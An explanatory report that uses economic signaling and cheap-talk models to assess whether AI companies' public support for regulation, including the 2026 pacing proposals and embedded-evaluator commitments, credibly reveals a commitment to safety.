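# AI developers' support for regulation: credible sign of safety commitment or cheap talk?

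## What does it mean for an AI developer to support regulation, and why is it hard to read?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. For several years, some of them have asked governments to regulate their industry, while backing some bills and fighting others. Most industries resist limits on what they may sell, so these requests attract attention, and people disagree about the motives behind them. A company may ask for rules because its leaders would accept lower profits in exchange for safer AI. But leaders unwilling to make that trade also have reasons to ask, because the request is easy to make and may please lawmakers, customers or investors.

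On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, which the industry now calls pacing. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that three competitors endorsed the idea within nine hours: Elon Musk of SpaceX (which now runs the former xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind.

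Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had also filed confidentially in June for an initial public offering (IPO), a firm's first sale of shares to the public (ABC News, *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing*, 2026; The Straits Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). On the day of the essay, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety work as one reason (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). Anthropic continued with its plans, and Olson put its expected sale at $100 billion, on a valuation of $2 trillion (*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, 2026).

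Observers drew very different conclusions. US Vice President JD Vance told reporters that the companies' appeals felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. The technology investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but ranked it below his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." When the same companies appealed again on 30 November, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, suggested that maybe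 people should just believe them.

### The forms that support takes

Developers' support for regulation is hard to interpret partly because "support" can mean anything from a sentence in an interview to a change in how a company works. The forms below run roughly from weakest to strongest, based on how much the company gives up and how hard each is to take back.

General calls for rules are a weak form of support. VandeHei and Allen quote Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, as saying in late November that "there is no path forward without regulation". This doesn't commit Microsoft to any particular rule. In his message of 12 September, Hassabis similarly called the direction correct and left the details for later.

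A published framework goes further because it lists what the rules should contain. Anthropic's framework, released in June 2026 with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, includes binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, set out that company's list in September. Its main items include common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Outsiders can hold a company to such a list when a real bill is introduced, but the company chose the contents and no legislature has to vote on them.

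Endorsement means public support for a named bill or rule. A bill has a specific text, sponsors and opponents, so a company that endorses it makes some enemies and will find it awkward to change sides. But a company gives up little if it endorses a bill after winning the amendments it wanted, or once passage is certain.

Companies can also supply draft text, lobby, and spend money on elections. These activities take staff, access and money, and they probably change outcomes more than any essay does. But companies can also use them to oppose regulation. An amendment can strengthen a bill or gut it, and the size of a lobbying budget shows how much a company cares but not which side it is on. No single form of support is strong evidence of a company's position, because a chief executive may praise regulation in public while the company's lobbyists work against the bill that would enact it.

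The strongest form of support is to follow a proposed rule before it is binding. In his essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. He committed Anthropic to this at once, without waiting for rivals or for a law. OpenAI has since made the same commitment, ABC News reported. Even then, the strength of the support depends on details. Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators, and expects that those working in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its salaries will eventually apply for jobs there.

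### What outsiders cannot see

Lawmakers would like to know how much profit a developer would give up for safety. In a simple model, there are two kinds of firm. A committed firm would give up profit for safety even if nobody were watching, and an uncommitted firm would not. Real companies fall somewhere between, and one might accept a loss of one billion dollars for safety but refuse to lose fifty billion. The simple model is still enough to show the problem.

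A company's accounts don't show whether it is committed to safety, because they record what it spent on safety but not what it would have spent if no customer, regulator or employee had cared. Safety work also makes models more reliable and easier to sell, so even an uncommitted firm will do a fair amount of it.

Competition also makes a developer's support for regulation harder to interpret. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes safe development as a possible collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies cannot adopt better practices on their own without falling behind. A committed firm might well want a law that slows everyone and yet decline to slow down alone. On 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for government, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another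 bid for regulatory capture". The dare is useful, but a refusal would prove less than he claims, because an uncommitted firm would refuse and so might a committed firm that expects a less careful rival to take its place. Amodei makes a version of this argument about China, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead allows.

### Signals and cheap talk

The rest of this report uses a few terms from economics and game theory. A signal is an act or statement that others observe and use to infer something they cannot see.

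Two people are each selling a used car. One car is sound and the other is not, and the buyer cannot tell which is which. Both sellers say that their car runs beautifully. This is cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make, cannot be checked and binds nobody. If a one-year warranty would add $800 to the price of a car, the owner of the sound car, who expects to pay about $100 for repairs that year, will gladly offer one. The owner of the bad car expects to pay $2,000 and will not. The warranty is a costly signal because it would cost the owner of the bad car more than they would gain from being believed, while the owner of the sound car can afford it. The buyer can now tell the sellers apart, which is called a separating outcome. If the warranty lasted only a week, the owner of the bad car could afford it too. Both sellers would then offer it and the buyer would learn nothing, which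 is called a pooling outcome.

An act of support for regulation separates committed developers from uncommitted ones only if it resembles the sellers' year-long warranty rather than the week-long one. Even an expensive act can fail to separate them if an uncommitted firm would earn the money back.

In a pooling outcome, the audience has no reason to change its mind. Karpf noticed a similar pattern in September among readers of the essay. Those who already thought of Amodei as the good AI executive saw responsible leadership in it, and those who took him for a huckster saw more of the same. The pooling was incomplete, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. But his opposition does not show that the executives who agreed were committed, because Meta's leaders may simply have judged their interests differently.

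CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. A public promise can therefore be a costly signal, if people can tell when the speaker has broken it. Altman's promise was hard to test. He said that AI progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and nobody outside OpenAI can observe how fast it would otherwise have been. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, an opinion piece of 16 September, objected that no company had named a forthcoming model that would arrive later because of pacing. Amodei partly answered this on 30 November, when he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

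Rosenstock cautions that what a signal conveys depends on how all kinds of senders use it, not on one sender's intentions. Calling a statement uninformative therefore doesn't accuse the speaker of lying, since even a true statement, like that of the sound car's owner, can be uninformative.

### The audiences

Unlike the sellers, who had one buyer to persuade, a developer that calls for regulation addresses at least five audiences at once, and each can offer it something different.

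Lawmakers can offer milder rules, or a hand in writing them. In September members of Congress were pressing to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz thought that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. The public can offer tolerance, which developers need while data centres are unpopular and warnings of doom are in the news. Customers can offer contracts, and may prefer a supplier known for caution. But they may also resent new rules. Olson points out that many American businesses save money by using open models, often Chinese ones, that strict rules might limit.

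Staff can offer or withdraw their labour. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Their employers have reason to listen, since Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI. Investors can offer capital, but they can also become alarmed. Markets around the world dipped on the Monday after the four executives spoke.

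Support is hard to interpret in large part because the same statement may hurt a company's standing with investors and help it with staff and lawmakers. Outsiders can only guess whether the statement hurt the company overall.

### The laws that recur

Much of the evidence about developers concerns a handful of measures:

- SB 1047 was a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test for and guard against catastrophic harm; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.
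- SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.
- The RAISE Act, a New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours.
- SB 315, an Illinois law of July 2026, requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.
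- The federal proposals are bills and drafts in Congress, none of them law by early December 2026. One recurring dispute is over preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on the same matter.

### Sincerity, merit and compliance

People who argue about a developer's support for regulation often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether the firm is sincere, whether the rule is good, and whether the firm will comply.

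Sacks's main objection to Amodei's plan is about its merits. He says that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a giant company can absorb and the makers of small custom models cannot. If he is right, the objection holds however much Amodei worries about safety. VandeHei and Allen report a reply that is also about the plan's merits. Safety advocates have long warned that smaller models, which anyone can download and alter, carry dangers of their own. Likewise, an audit rule that catches dangerous models will catch them even if the company that lobbied for it mainly wanted to burden its competitors.

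Karpf separates Amodei's sincerity from the merits of the plan more carefully than most. He thinks Amodei means what he writes, but he rejects the plan. He argues that bank supervision works because the government places supervisors in the banks and can impose heavy fines, whereas monitors who depend on the company they watch may end up like Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Karpf slightly overstates his case when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since the September essay already asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. By 30 November, Amodei was saying that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied.

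Compliance also depends on how commitments are worded. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured in 2023 and that fifteen companies eventually signed. In the first round, the commitments applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, so a company could release a model that only matched the frontier without having any obligations under them. The developers signed another voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, and two months later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

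A developer's sincerity matters most when its commitments are voluntary. When a law is enforced with inspections and fines, even an uncommitted firm has reason to obey, so lawmakers don't need to know whether the firm is sincere. They have much less recourse if they rely on a voluntary promise and misjudge the firm that made it.

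## When does a costly act show that a firm is committed to safety?

Lawmakers who must judge a developer before they know how it will behave are in much the same position as an employer hiring a stranger. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analyzed what such an employer can learn from applicants' choices. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, and may not find out until long after the hire. They can see some traits that applicants cannot change, such as age, and others that applicants can change at a cost, such as education. Spence calls only the changeable traits signals, and their costs include time and effort as well as money.

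Suppose some workers produce 1 for the employer and others produce 2. School teaches them nothing useful, but the more productive workers find it easier, so y units of education cost them y/2 and cost the others y. The employer guesses that anyone with at least t units produces 2, and pays those workers 2 and everyone else 1. Since pay rises only at t, each worker chooses either t units or none.

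A less productive worker gets 2 − t by studying and 1 otherwise, so doesn't study if t is greater than 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − t/2 by studying and 1 otherwise, so studies if t is less than 2. When t is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, and the employer's guess is right. At t = 1.5, for example, studying would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive worker with 1.25, while either would get 1 without studying.

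If education instead costs both kinds of worker the full y, nobody studies at t = 1.5, because anyone who did would end up with 0.5. If the employer lowers t to 0.8, everybody studies and ends up with 1.2. The employer learns nothing in either case, however much the workers spend. Spence therefore calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs productive workers less. For the same reason, a developer that spends $100 million on safety research mainly shows that it has the money, unless the spending would have been less worthwhile for an uncommitted firm.

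A signal can also be informative without doing any good. If the workers were split evenly between the two kinds and employers ignored education, everyone would earn the average of 1.5, which is more than either kind ends up with when t is 1.5.

In Spence's model, an employer who hires many people and guesses wrong will eventually notice and change the pay scale. Lawmakers have less chance to correct their mistakes, because they deal with only a handful of frontier developers and may never learn what a firm would have done without pressure. They could therefore misread endorsements for years.

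### An endorsement with numbers

A hypothetical bill requires outside audits and bars the release of models that fail them. A committed firm already does most of this, so compliance would cost it $10 million. An uncommitted firm would have to fix whatever the auditors found and hold back products it would otherwise have sold, at a cost of $60 million. Either firm would gain $40 million worth of contracts, recruits and goodwill if others believed it was committed.

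If we ignore the effort of announcing it, endorsing the bill costs a firm something only if it changes whether the bill passes. Suppose the endorsement raises the chance of passage by p. The expected cost is then 10p for the committed firm and 60p for the uncommitted one. The committed firm always gains by endorsing, because its expected cost is at most 10 and the benefit is 40. The uncommitted firm also gains unless 60p exceeds 40, which requires p to be above two thirds. If p is below two thirds, both firms endorse the bill and lawmakers cannot tell them apart.

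Two thirds is an enormous effect for one company's endorsement to have on a bill's chance of passing. Even raising that chance from 20% to 50% would be a major lobbying success, but it would cost the uncommitted firm only $18 million on average, less than half of what it gains. Backing a bill that is sure to fail or sure to pass costs almost nothing, because p is close to zero in both cases. For p to exceed two thirds, the bill must have less than a one-in-three chance without the firm's endorsement and more than a two-in-three chance with it, and few firms are that important. When several firms endorse a bill together, each firm's p is only what its own endorsement adds.

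The threshold for p is the value of being believed divided by an uncommitted firm's cost of compliance. It is lower when being believed is worth less or when the bill would cost an uncommitted firm more.

| Case ($ millions) | Value of being believed | Cost to committed firm | Cost to uncommitted firm | Endorsement separates the firms if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 10 | 60 | above 2/3 |
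| Audience offers less | 12 | 10 | 60 | above 1/5 |
| Bill is much stricter for uncommitted firms | 40 | 10 | 200 | above 1/5 |
| Bill is strict and hurts both | 40 | 100 | 200 | between 1/5 and 2/5 |
| Endorsing also angers investors, at a cost of 25 | 15 after that cost | 10 | 60 | above 1/4 |

When the bill is strict enough to hurt both firms, even the committed firm keeps quiet once p exceeds two fifths, so a firm's silence about a demanding bill is poor evidence that it doesn't care about safety. Angering investors costs both firms the same amount, so that cost could not separate them by itself. But it reduces what the uncommitted firm gains by pretending to be committed, so a less decisive endorsement is enough to tell the two apart.

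Amendments have the opposite effect. If lobbyists cut the uncommitted firm's compliance cost from $60 million to $35 million, the firm will endorse the bill however likely it is to pass, because complying would cost less than the firm gains from being believed. The same is true if the bill would earn the firm enough money by burdening its competitors.

Even an endorsement that passes this test shows only that the bill would cost the firm little. A developer whose customers are banks and hospitals may already pay for audits because those customers insist on them. It could endorse the audit bill as cheaply as a committed firm could, so lawmakers would be wrong to infer from the endorsement that it would also accept a limit on what it may train. Similarly, Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal may correlate with one kind of ability and not another.

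### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists study costly signals because governments often need others to believe their threats and promises. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces one solution to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed in the 1950s that a state could make a commitment believable by making it hard to abandon. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared this tying of hands with sinking costs, where a leader takes a costly step at the start, such as mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that the two differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Quek calls the other two possible combinations installment costs and reducible costs.

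A developer ties its hands if its chief executive publicly promises to accept outside audits whether or not a law requires them, and staff or customers would punish the firm for backing out. A firm that keeps the promise loses nothing by making it. But the promise is weak if the punishment would be mild or the firm can rewrite the promise. Axios (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had softened its policy of pausing the development of potentially dangerous models, and would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Private assurances bind a firm even less. In the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, readers argued about whether Claude 3 had broken an understanding that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier, and one observed that nobody had quotes of what senior staff had supposedly said in private.

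Sunk costs are expenses that a firm pays up front and cannot recover. For example, a developer might build a testing facility for government inspectors before any law requires one. CSET lists test facilities, along with licensing and registration requirements, as examples of sunk costs in AI. Spending this money does not prevent the firm from later lobbying against the inspectors' budget.

Installment costs are incurred in the future, whatever happens. A developer that agrees to host resident evaluators for five years, or to pay for an audit every year, takes on such costs. Quek distinguishes between payments that the sender of a signal cannot escape and those it could stop. Most voluntary audits are easy to stop, so something else, such as a contract, has to hold the firm to them.

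The sender pays a reducible cost at the start but can recover it by following through. Suppose a bill would require every developer to run an incident-reporting system, and one firm builds its system before the vote. If the bill passes, the firm has already paid for part of its compliance, but if the firm helps defeat the bill, it has wasted the money unless the system is useful anyway. Quek compares this to packing your bags after a quarrel, which makes a threat to move out more believable partly because it makes moving out easier.

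Most real acts combine several of these kinds of cost. In Quek's example, a foreign military base has sunk construction costs and running costs that continue as long as the base is open. An AI testing facility would combine the two in much the same way.

### Do people believe costly signals?

Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each participant one of the four kinds of cost, and then a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

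| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost raised credibility only when the sender could recover it. For the other three kinds, the signal with a cost of 2 scored slightly lower than the free one, though these small gaps could be chance. High sunk costs clearly raised credibility, and high tied-hands costs raised it less strongly. For installment costs, the difference between the free and the expensive signal could also be chance, and Quek suggests that people discount future costs. If the public judges companies the same way, a developer that gives up a little for safety may get no more credit than one that gives up nothing, and a promise of yearly audits may impress people less than it should.

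These numbers should be read with caution because the ratings for free signals ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four kinds, even though a cost of zero is the same for every kind. The wording of the question therefore made more difference than going from no cost to a high cost did for three of the four kinds. Participants were also told exactly how costly the signal was, which outsiders rarely know about an AI company.

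More importantly, the experiment measured whether people believe a signal, not whether they are right to. Quek's paper also describes an earlier experiment by Quek that examined both senders and receivers. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal did carry information. But their opponents were equally likely to back down whether or not they saw the signal.

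### Reassurance is harder than threat

Quek's participants were judging a threat, whereas a developer that supports regulation is trying to reassure people. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues that credible reassurance is systematically harder than a credible threat. In principle, a credible signal only has to be costly for a dishonest sender. A government that means its threat loses nothing by staking its reputation on it, because it never expects to back down. But states usually show peaceful intentions by cutting their forces, passing up easy expansion, accepting arms control on terms that favour the other side, or buying defensive weapons when offensive ones are more efficient. These steps often leave an honest state more exposed to third parties, so honest states hesitate and settle for small gestures, which dishonest states can copy.

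AI developers have the same difficulty, because a firm that slows down alone may fall behind. Rosenstock warns that expensive signals of good intent might be incompatible with competitive success. If so, the most convincing signals may be ones that a firm cannot send without losing ground to competitors, and we should expect few of them even from firms that care a great deal about safety.

Yoder adds that rising powers have a special reason to feign cooperation because, while they are weak, they gain by avoiding opposition, whatever they plan to do later. American observers in the early 2000s had trouble judging China's intentions because a hostile China would also have cooperated while its economy grew. A state's failure to cooperate also reveals little about its intentions. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not tell whether a protectionist United States objected to an open world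 economy or was leaving Britain to maintain it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to a United States that might gain overwhelming power from AI. They worry that sums that look large today could become trivial after an AI-driven boom, and that the country's leaders or their aims could change before a promise comes due. They write about governments, but both worries also apply to companies. A developer that needs lawmakers' goodwill in 2026 may not need it in 2030, and may have different leaders by then.

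Another obstacle Yoder identifies is that outsiders often cannot tell which of a sender's goals explains a friendly act. The best-known attempt to interpret AI companies' signals had this problem.

### Claude's delay and GPT-4's system card

In October 2023, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, in which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of cost to AI. One case study compared two developers. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and how the company tested for them. *Decoding Intentions* says that researchers received the card well, but that it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. The paper attributes this to the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier, which overshadowed the card's message and alarmed competitors into rushing. Google had set up a "green lane" to release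 products more quickly.

A simpler explanation, suggested by Spence's model, is that an uncommitted firm could easily afford to write a system card, which costs little compared with the revenue from a product like GPT-4.

*Decoding Intentions* is more favorable to Anthropic, which held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. The paper classes the lost revenue as an installment cost and says the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. It also cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

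The comparison caused trouble because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. According to Futurism, which cites The New York Times, Sam Altman reprimanded her in an email and said the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. In November the board dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, and Toner resigned. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report that Altman had set board members against each other to force her out over the paper. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern, who thought Altman was using "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext to gain a majority on the board. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner later accused Altman of repeated dishonesty.

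None of this shows whether the paper was right about Claude. Toner was hardly a neutral judge of OpenAI, but she was one of its directors, and in praising a competitor in print she was at least not flattering her own company.

The more serious objection is that a company can have commercial reasons to delay a product. It may lack the computing power to serve millions of users, or the product may be unfinished. Suppose, as before, that being believed is worth $40 million, and that a delay would lose either kind of firm $50 million in sales. An uncommitted firm would not delay. A committed firm that valued the extra safety at $20 million would, because its net loss of $30 million is less than the $40 million it gains from being believed. If the product is not ready and the delay would lose only $15 million in sales, both firms will delay, and both can say they did it for safety.

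Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by delaying Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That is a very large loss, but the strength of a signal depends on the loss the firm expected when it made the decision. In 2022 hardly anyone knew how popular chatbots would be, and even OpenAI released ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview", so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less than it did. It kept waiting until March 2023, after the demand had become obvious, but by then a rival's chatbot was already on the market and waiting could do less to prevent a race. I'd therefore count the delay as modest evidence of commitment, weaker than the eventual loss suggests.

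On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks, as CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. It first gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences. When Anthropic later released a related model, Fable, Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* remarked that this seemed to support cynics, who could ask why a company so worried about Mythos would release Fable at all, though the article found Anthropic's actions understandable. A restricted release may cost a company little if the chosen partners are also the customers who would have paid the most. To judge how much Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos, or by delaying training for six weeks later that year, outsiders would need to know what it could otherwise have sold and whether it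 had the computing power to do so.

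## Can a statement that costs nothing still be informative?

Most of what lawmakers get from developers is statements, made in essays, interviews, testimony and private briefings. An uncommitted firm can make the same statements just as easily as a committed one, but they can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. A taxi driver believes the address a passenger gives because a passenger who lied would end up in the wrong place. A used-car seller is less believable because the seller wants the buyer to think well of the car whether or not it is sound.

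*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something a listener does not and can say anything without penalty. The listener then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want similar but not identical things, the speaker's statements can be informative but imprecise. In effect, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

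### How strict should the rule be?

Suppose a legislator is deciding how strictly to regulate AI models, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest rule under discussion). The right level depends on how dangerous the models are, which a developer knows but she does not. Before hearing from the developer, she thinks every level is equally likely to be right. Her loss is the square of the distance between the rule she picks and the right one, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1.

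The developer's losses work the same way, except that its ideal rule is stricter than hers by an amount b, called its bias. It might want a stricter rule because it worries more than she does, or because the rule would hurt its rivals. Both motives have the same effect in the model.

Let b be 0.1. If the legislator took the developer's figures at face value, the developer would report 0.6 whenever the truth was 0.5. She would learn to subtract 0.1, it would start adding 0.2, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But two broad messages can still be informative. The developer says "a light rule will do" when the right level is below 0.3 and "we need a strict rule" when it is above. The legislator then picks the middle of the range indicated, which is 0.15 after the first message and 0.65 after the second.

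If the right level is 0.2, for example, the developer would like a rule of 0.3. Asking for a strict rule would produce a rule of 0.65, which is 0.35 too high for the developer, whereas the light rule is only 0.15 too low, so the developer tells the truth. If the right level is 0.3, the developer would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two rules. Both messages then suit it equally well, so the dividing line is at 0.3.

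The developer must be similarly indifferent at every dividing line. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, that the lines must therefore satisfy aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b, so each range is 4b wider than the one below it. With two messages, the lower range is (1 − 4b)/2 wide, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1 and zero when b is 0.25. If b is 0.25 or more, the developer would ask for a strict rule whatever the truth, so the legislator learns nothing.

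The table gives the best outcome for several biases, calculated with the average-loss formula in Jiang's *Module 4* (2025), teaching notes from Duke University.

| Bias b | Number of messages | Dividing lines | Legislator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The developer's average loss is always the legislator's plus b², so the developer also does better when its statements are more informative. It can therefore gain by bringing its interests closer to hers, or by seeming to.

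Many developers presumably want weaker rules than the legislator does. With a bias of 0.1 towards leniency, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and "we need a strict rule" now means that the right level is between 0.7 and 1. Whichever way the developer leans, the message that goes against its bias is more precise.

Talk could convey as much as these figures show, but it may convey less. Another outcome is always possible, which Wolitzky calls babbling, where the listener ignores everything the speaker says and the speaker therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. For example, a legislator who has decided that no AI executive can be trusted will learn nothing from the honest ones.

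The legislator may also be unsure of a developer's bias. Jiang describes a model by Morgan and Stocken of stock analysts, some of whom share investors' interests while others do not. In the model, investors can believe analysts' bad news but not their good news. By the same logic, a legislator who suspects that some developers want lax rules should trust developers' warnings more than their reassurances. If she also suspects that others want to burden their rivals, she has reason to discount both.

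A legislator may learn more by asking several developers. In one arrangement Wolitzky describes, the listener threatens to do something that all the speakers dislike if their reports differ. Each speaker then has a reason to tell the truth if it expects the others to. But firms that can hear one another can also settle on the same exaggeration. The three executives who endorsed pacing in September were responding to Amodei's essay, so a legislator shouldn't treat them as independent witnesses.

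### Claims about the firm itself

Nearly every developer wants lawmakers to think it is committed to safety, whether or not it is. Talk cannot convey anything when the speaker wants the same simple response whatever the truth, as when a job applicant, qualified or not, wants an employer to say yes. But how much a firm wants a testing rule can depend on how dangerous such models are, so "models like ours need outside testing" may be informative even when "we put safety first" is not.

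Comparisons are a partial exception. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer wants at most one. If the seller praises both, the buyer learns nothing and buys half the time. If the seller reveals which is better, the buyer expects that good to be worth more and buys two thirds of the time. The seller earns the same on either good, so it has no reason to lie about which is better.

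A developer could similarly be believable when it says that audits would do more good than licensing, if both would cost it about the same. If audits would cost it less, it may be saying so only for that reason.

### When investors are listening too

A developer that speaks in public also has to consider how its other audiences will interpret its words. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, found that a second listener can make a speaker more honest ("discipline") or destroy credibility the speaker would have had in private ("subversion").

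Suppose a developer knows whether the risk from its next model is high or low, and can either sound the alarm or reassure people. If it sounds the alarm, a legislator invites it to help write the rules. The invitation is worth $30 million if the risk is high, because strict rules are then on their way, but only $10 million if it is low. An investor responds to the alarm by paying $20 million less for the firm's shares, whether the risk is high or low. The table shows what the developer gains by sounding the alarm instead of reassuring people, if its listeners believe it. In the last two columns, the investor instead takes alarm as a sign of powerful technology and pays $20 million more.

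| True risk | Gain from legislator ($ millions) | Investor punishes alarm | Total | Investor rewards alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | +30 | −20 | +10 | +20 | +50 |
| Low | +10 | −20 | −10 | +20 | +30 |

The developer would always warn the legislator in private and never warn the first investor in private, so neither could believe what it told them. In public, the developer gains $10 million by warning when the risk is high and loses $10 million by warning when it is low, so it tells the truth and both listeners can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that is tempted to exaggerate its profits to get a high bond rating and to understate them to keep wage demands low.

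With the second investor, the developer warns of danger whether or not the danger is real. The legislator can therefore no longer learn anything from the warning, even if its wording is exactly the same as before.

An investor's displeasure makes a warning informative only if it outweighs the legislator's reward when the risk is low but not when it is high. If the legislator's favour were worth $30 million in both cases, the developer would always warn, despite the first investor. If the investor's displeasure cost $40 million, the developer would never warn. AI developers may also have investors of both kinds, in which case the comparison should use their combined effect on the firm.

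A small change to the example produces subversion. Suppose that a warning now leads the legislator to impose a strict rule, and that an unnecessary strict rule would cost the developer $10 million. In a private meeting, the developer would be honest, because it gains $30 million by warning when the risk is high and loses $10 million by warning when it is low. If an investor who rewards warnings is also listening, the developer gains $10 million even from a false one, so its public warnings are no longer credible.

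Farrell and Gibbons proved that in a model with only two possible truths, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three possible truths, a speaker may be credible in private but have nothing credible to say in public. In laboratory experiments, Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found that adding a second listener changed what speakers told the first. Speakers also conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honesty than in games where it predicts only uninformative messages.

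A similar mechanism might make endorsements somewhat informative even when they have no effect on a bill. Foster (2020), in *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, studies public gestures that are free and change nothing, such as cosponsoring bills. The paper begins with Franklin Roosevelt's line "Judge me by the enemies I have made." Endorsing a bill that is certain to pass could still be informative if annoying the bill's opponents would hurt an uncommitted firm more than a committed one.

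### When rivals are listening

Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a firm that raises money while a competitor watches. The firm knows how strong demand is, but the competitor does not (Wanzenried, 2002, *Signaling with Capital Structure Revisited*). If demand is strong, the firm wants investors to know so that they offer it better terms, but the news may also encourage the competitor to expand.

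The firm in this model communicates through its choice of financing, which is not cheap talk. But Gertner and colleagues found that often every reasonable outcome is pooling, meaning that firms with good and bad prospects choose the same financing. Investors break even on average, so they can offer better terms to firms with good prospects only by offering worse terms to those with bad prospects. Averaged over both kinds, the firm gains nothing by informing investors, so only the competitor's reaction matters.

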